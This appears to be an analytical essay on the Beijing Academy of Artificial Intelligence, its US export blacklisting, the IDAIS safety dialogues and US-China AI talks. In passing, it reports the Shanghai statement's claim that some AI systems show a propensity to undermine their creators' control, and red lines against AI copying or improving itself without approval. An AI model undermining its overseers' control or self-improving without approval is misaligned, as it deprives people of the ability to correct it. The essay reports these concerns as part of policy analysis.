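This fits the pattern of the IDAIS signatures. Huang's known committee post is the domestic one at the cyberspace association, where he and Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory are the two vice-chairs. The committee later published the first officially promoted collection of Chinese-language text for AI, which is more useful for building models than for making them safe.

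Huang may not have missed much by being left off CnAISDA's list. As of mid-2025 the association had no staff or budget of its own, and Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body". Its main purpose is to represent China abroad. In July 2025 it also brought AI safety to a larger audience at home by hosting the World AI Conference's first plenary session on the subject, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

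### Do they mean it?

In a 2024 podcast, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI described the view, which had become influential in the West, that AI is a zero-sum contest and that China does not care about the risks or is unlikely to act on them. If that view is right, Huang's warnings might be for show.

Most of those warnings were given to Chinese audiences, which counts against this. Elmgren takes more seriously the possibility that some experts talk about safety to join a global class of "farsighted technical visionaries". He finds this likelier when their interest is recent and shallow. Huang's interest goes back to 2015, so by that standard this motive seems less likely in his case.

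Politics makes it harder to judge whether Chinese experts mean what they say. Elmgren notes that they generally avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat messages on instruction, but have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't settled its view. Huang's remarks of June 2026 are good evidence that he is sincere. The usual official formula is that AI must be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but Huang told a large conference in Beijing that control was probably unrealistic. He is unlikely to have said this to reassure foreigners, and even less likely to have said it on the Party's instruction.

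Huang still has an interest in how his warnings are received. When the head of a laboratory tells Chinese officials that superhuman machines are coming, he is also making a case for funding the laboratory. He can sincerely believe the warning and still spend the money on making AI more capable.

The state's motives are easier to doubt than Huang's. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's experts are genuinely worried, but that the Party may support them largely because it wants to take part in international discussions. "Safety" comes before "development" in CnAISDA's English name but after it in the Chinese name, and in 2025 its website was only in English.

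The evidence on the other side includes documents that the leadership addressed to its own officials. China's revised emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics. Two months later, the readout of a Politburo study session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for risk warnings and emergency response. These documents are hard to dismiss as diplomacy, though they don't show that the leadership shares Huang's specific fears. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In 2026, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell whether talk of restricting China's open models came from concern about alignment or from fear of leaking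 technology.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) raises a different objection that would apply even if everyone were sincere. It supports dialogue on catastrophic risks, but argues that the Party's goals constrain Chinese scientists and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". On FlagEval, for example, a foreign institute could reasonably work with BAAI on the cyberattack tests, but it would not want to help a model get better at defending the guiding position of Marxism.

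American security analysts often start from capabilities rather than intentions. *Red Lines* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, argues that advanced Chinese AI poses "a serious and growing threat" to the United States. At least seven Chinese developers now make formidable systems and release them for anyone to download. That argument depends little on what a developer's chairman believes about safety. Elmgren and Guest had allowed for this kind of worry in 2024, when they recommended BAAI as a partner for cooperation but warned that some forms of engagement with Chinese institutions might do more harm than good.

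## Why did the United States blacklist BAAI, and what has changed since?

The US government put BAAI on the Entity List on 25 March 2025, alleging that it had obtained American technology to help modernise China's military. BAAI denies this. Its conference still attracts well-known foreign speakers, but BAAI has become much less visible in the international safety dialogues. The listing may be part of the reason, though some other causes predate it.

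### The accusation and BAAI's reply

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, gave a three-sentence explanation in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). It accused BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring and trying to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization". It also said the two had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes, which it called contrary to US interests.

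Officials may list an organisation only if they have reasonable cause for suspicion "based on specific and articulable facts". They did not publish those facts for BAAI, and the notice names no purchase, supplier, military customer or model. The government may have good secret evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

The bureau accused both organisations of developing models and chips without saying which did what, so it is also hard to tell what BAAI in particular is supposed to have done. BAAI is best known for models, so the accusation about chips may mainly concern the company. The notice lists the two at neighbouring units on the same floor of a building in Haidian, which suggests some connection but doesn't show what it is.

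In its press release that day, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), the bureau used looser wording, describing BAAI and 11 others as developing AI, supercomputers and chips for Chinese users with "close ties to the country's military-industrial complex". That is a weaker charge, since a customer with military ties may want a model for other purposes. The case against the other companies in the same notice was more specific. Six were subsidiaries of Inspur, a server maker already on the list, and four had ties to Sugon, which the government had listed in 2019 for building supercomputers that the military used.

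BAAI said it was shocked and called the decision "without any factual basis", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It also demanded that the US government revoke the decision, Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*. News reports quoted the academy's statement rather than Huang.

BAAI defended itself by citing its openness. It said it had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets, with more than 600 million downloads, and had actively participated in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, China Daily).

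Neither point answers the accusation. A laboratory that publishes 200 models can also do unpublished military work, and hosting a meeting about red lines has no bearing on who bought which chips. But the accusation is hard to answer in detail because it includes no details. The public evidence doesn't settle whether BAAI worked for the military.

### What the listing restricts

Suppliers now need a licence to send BAAI anything covered by the US Export Administration Regulations, which includes ordinary software as well as advanced chips. Officials review applications with a "presumption of denial", so an applicant has to persuade them to make an exception. The ten Inspur and Sugon-linked companies face a slightly harsher "policy of denial".

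The restriction also covers some goods made outside the United States with American technology, so a manufacturer in Taiwan may need an American licence to supply BAAI with a chip.

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds organisations to the list by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. Any one of these departments can therefore keep BAAI on the list, and the Defense Department has the most obvious reason to do so.

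The regulations do not cover information that is already public. They treat research as published if anyone can get it without restriction, for example in a journal, on a website or at an open conference. Research that scientists intend to publish has a similar exemption. In practice the division is roughly this:

| Activity | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Selling BAAI an American AI chip | Yes |
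| Sending BAAI unpublished American code or technical know-how | Yes |
| Publishing a paper that BAAI's staff can read | No |
| Downloading BAAI's open models | No |
| Presenting published research at BAAI's conference | No |
| Signing a joint statement with BAAI's staff | No |

The listing can restrict conversations too, because explaining unpublished technology to someone can count as exporting it. An American laboratory can discuss with BAAI whether AI should ever copy itself, but it might need a licence to explain its unpublished tests for that ability. The listing therefore allows the sort of dialogue that BAAI hosted in 2024 but hinders joint safety testing, which would be the natural next step.

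Institutions may also avoid a blacklisted organization when the law doesn't require it. After the US government listed Huawei in 2019, the IEEE, a professional association for engineers, stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed this within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. A university's lawyers have similar reasons to be cautious, since they gain little by approving a visit to BAAI and the university could face heavy penalties if they are wrong. It's unclear how often institutions have avoided BAAI for this reason, because there is no public record of invitations that were never sent.

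### Did cooperation suffer?

The Wire China predicted that the blacklisting would make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI risks. The best evidence for this is the list of signatories from the fourth IDAIS meeting, held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, four months after the blacklisting. IDAIS names 32 signatories, none from BAAI. Even Zhang Hongjiang, who had signed all three earlier statements, did not sign this one.

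Zhipu was also missing, although its people had signed in both Beijing and Venice. The United States had blacklisted Zhipu in January 2025, and the blacklist could well be why both organisations dropped out at the same meeting.

But people from organisations that were not on the blacklist dropped out as well. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had also signed all three earlier statements, and Yang Yaodong of Peking University had signed two, but neither signed in Shanghai. The meeting had new Chinese hosts, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and five signatories came from them. The change of hosts can explain much of the change in signatories.

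Cooperation with other Chinese institutions continued. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Shanghai statement alongside two people from CAICT. The signatories took a stronger position than before, saying that some existing AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations and an international body to help set red lines that countries could verify. Afterwards, they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives, as the scientists in Beijing had done the year before.

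The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the four founders of the series among the signatories, but it's unclear whether anyone from BAAI signed.

The Beijing red lines were mostly about what AI might do by itself, but in London the signatories concentrated on people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They expected that within a year people with few resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of a state, according to the full text in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). They wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They thought delays especially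 important for models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot take these back. This position is awkward for BAAI, which had defended itself by pointing to how many models it gives away.

The steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also has no members from BAAI. Its five members from Chinese institutions are Brian Tse of Concordia AI, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhou Bowen. BAAI's researchers could still have contributed to the text.

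BAAI's own conference has fared better and still attracts prominent foreign speakers. Bengio spoke there in June 2025, little more than two months after the listing. *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (Liu, 2026) reports that two American winners of the award addressed the opening ceremony a year later. Whitfield Diffie, a founder of modern cryptography, spoke in person, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), spoke by video. Nvidia researchers also attended the 2026 conference, although the company needs a licence to sell chips to BAAI.

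The opening focused less on severe risks than the 2023 safety forum had. Diffie talked about using AI to test cryptographic systems and was optimistic about relations between people and machines. Barto said reinforcement learning would be central to autonomous, self-improving AI, and the conference's topics included "AI self-evolution". In March 2024 BAAI's leaders had signed a statement against AI improving itself without human approval. The conference's noticeable enthusiasm for self-improving AI is compatible with that statement if people approve each step.

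The programme still covered safety. Diffie spoke with Li Chaozhuo, an AI security researcher at BAAI, and Huang expressed doubt that people could control AI agents. Some of the 25 thematic seminars may also have dealt with severe risks. The listing doesn't seem to have stopped prominent foreigners from talking to BAAI, though they now seem to discuss catastrophe less.

### Other reasons for BAAI's absence

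American policy had already changed before the listing. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit (Davies, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, 2025). That July, Donald Trump announced a low-regulation strategy for American dominance in AI, days before Shanghai's World AI Conference (Dawn, *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*, 2025). These decisions made cooperation with China harder in general, but they don't explain why other Chinese institutions took over from BAAI.

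The launch of CnAISDA a month before the listing explains more, because it gave foreigners an obvious organization to approach. Concordia AI reported that an official at China's state planning agency publicly confirmed in July 2025 that the government had supported CnAISDA's creation. In a Carnegie Endowment study published after the listing, Singer and colleagues still thought CnAISDA opened several routes for working on shared catastrophic risks. BAAI is a member, so foreigners can meet its staff through the network without BAAI hosting.

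The other big change was Shanghai's growing prominence. Premier Li Qiang spoke at the city's World AI Conference in July 2024, eight months before the listing, and again in 2025. No official that senior had attended before 2024. The 2025 conference included CnAISDA's plenary and 16 other forums on AI safety and governance, about the same number of forums as the year before.

Holding the IDAIS meeting just before the conference made it easy for the scientists to meet powerful people. Hinton met Chen Jining, a former mayor of Beijing who was by then Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member. Concordia AI thinks this was Hinton's first visit to China. If so, he must have joined BAAI's 2024 meeting remotely.

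Xi Jinping gave the keynote at WAIC in July 2026, his first appearance at the conference, according to DW. The day before, 29 countries had founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo had the impression that China's safety institutions were specialising, with Shanghai building the tools to evaluate advanced models and Beijing working out which risks mattered. But the Beijing institutions he had in mind were Tsinghua and Zeng Yi's Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and he didn't mention BAAI. He probably saw more of Shanghai's institutions because the conference was there, but that doesn't explain why he noticed other Beijing institutions and not BAAI.

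IDAIS had also never used the same local partner twice, and had already partnered with the Berggruen Institute in Venice six months before the listing. Even without the listing, BAAI would probably have lost its place as the main host of these conversations. The listing is a better explanation for why Zhang and Wang Zhongyuan stopped signing, but still only a plausible one.

### The official talks

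The US and Chinese governments had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024, before the listing, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, so the listing didn't cause the break in official talks either. During Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026, the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said it would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors" and that he expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks.

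In September, after Xi's state visit to the United States, the governments announced that they had also agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

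Xinhua described the meeting planned for November as the "next round", which implies an earlier one. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said only that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) An incident channel is a modest commitment, but it is more practical than a statement of shared concern if both governments decide what counts as an incident and respond when the channel is used.

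BAAI has no known part in any of this. Xinhua's announcement mentions no research institutes, and the Chinese experts whom Concordia AI quoted on the May agreement came from Tsinghua, Fudan University and a foreign policy think tank. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, called for a way to communicate about AI incidents just before the May summit. Four months later the governments agreed to create one, though that doesn't prove that Xiao influenced them.

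### Will the United States remove BAAI from the list?

BAAI is probably still on the list. Removing it would require a unanimous vote. In July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin, who had attended the Shanghai conference, was still waiting for any sign that the government would remove Chinese organisations. Xinhua's announcement in September didn't mention any removals.

Graylin reports that the most frequent request from his Chinese contacts was for the United States to take firms off its sanctions, export-control and risk lists. They saw this as an easy way for the US government to show good faith, and cared more about it than about tariffs. He names Alibaba and Tencent as companies lobbying against their designations, but doesn't mention BAAI.

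The requests cover more than one list. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to a separate list of companies it accuses of helping the Chinese military, according to Space War's *Beijing says 'firmly opposed' to US blacklist of Chinese companies*. A month earlier, the US government had cleared Alibaba and about nine other Chinese technology firms to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, The Next Web reported, although none had shipped by then. So a company can be on the Pentagon's list and still have permission to buy advanced chips, while all license applications for exports to BAAI face a presumption of denial.

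Some of Graylin's contacts argued that the chip restrictions harm safety because a lab short of computing power will cut back on testing first. The argument is plausible for some labs but weak for BAAI, which produced little safety research even before the listing.

Graylin suggests a trial in which the United States would remove a few non-sensitive firms from the blacklist and could put them back if the trial failed. He acknowledges the objection that this would give China real capability in exchange for goodwill. Removing BAAI would be a fitting gesture because it has a history of hosting Western scientists. But US officials are unlikely to regard it as non-sensitive, since they have accused it of building AI for defence. Large companies such as Alibaba also have more money and influence to press their own cases.
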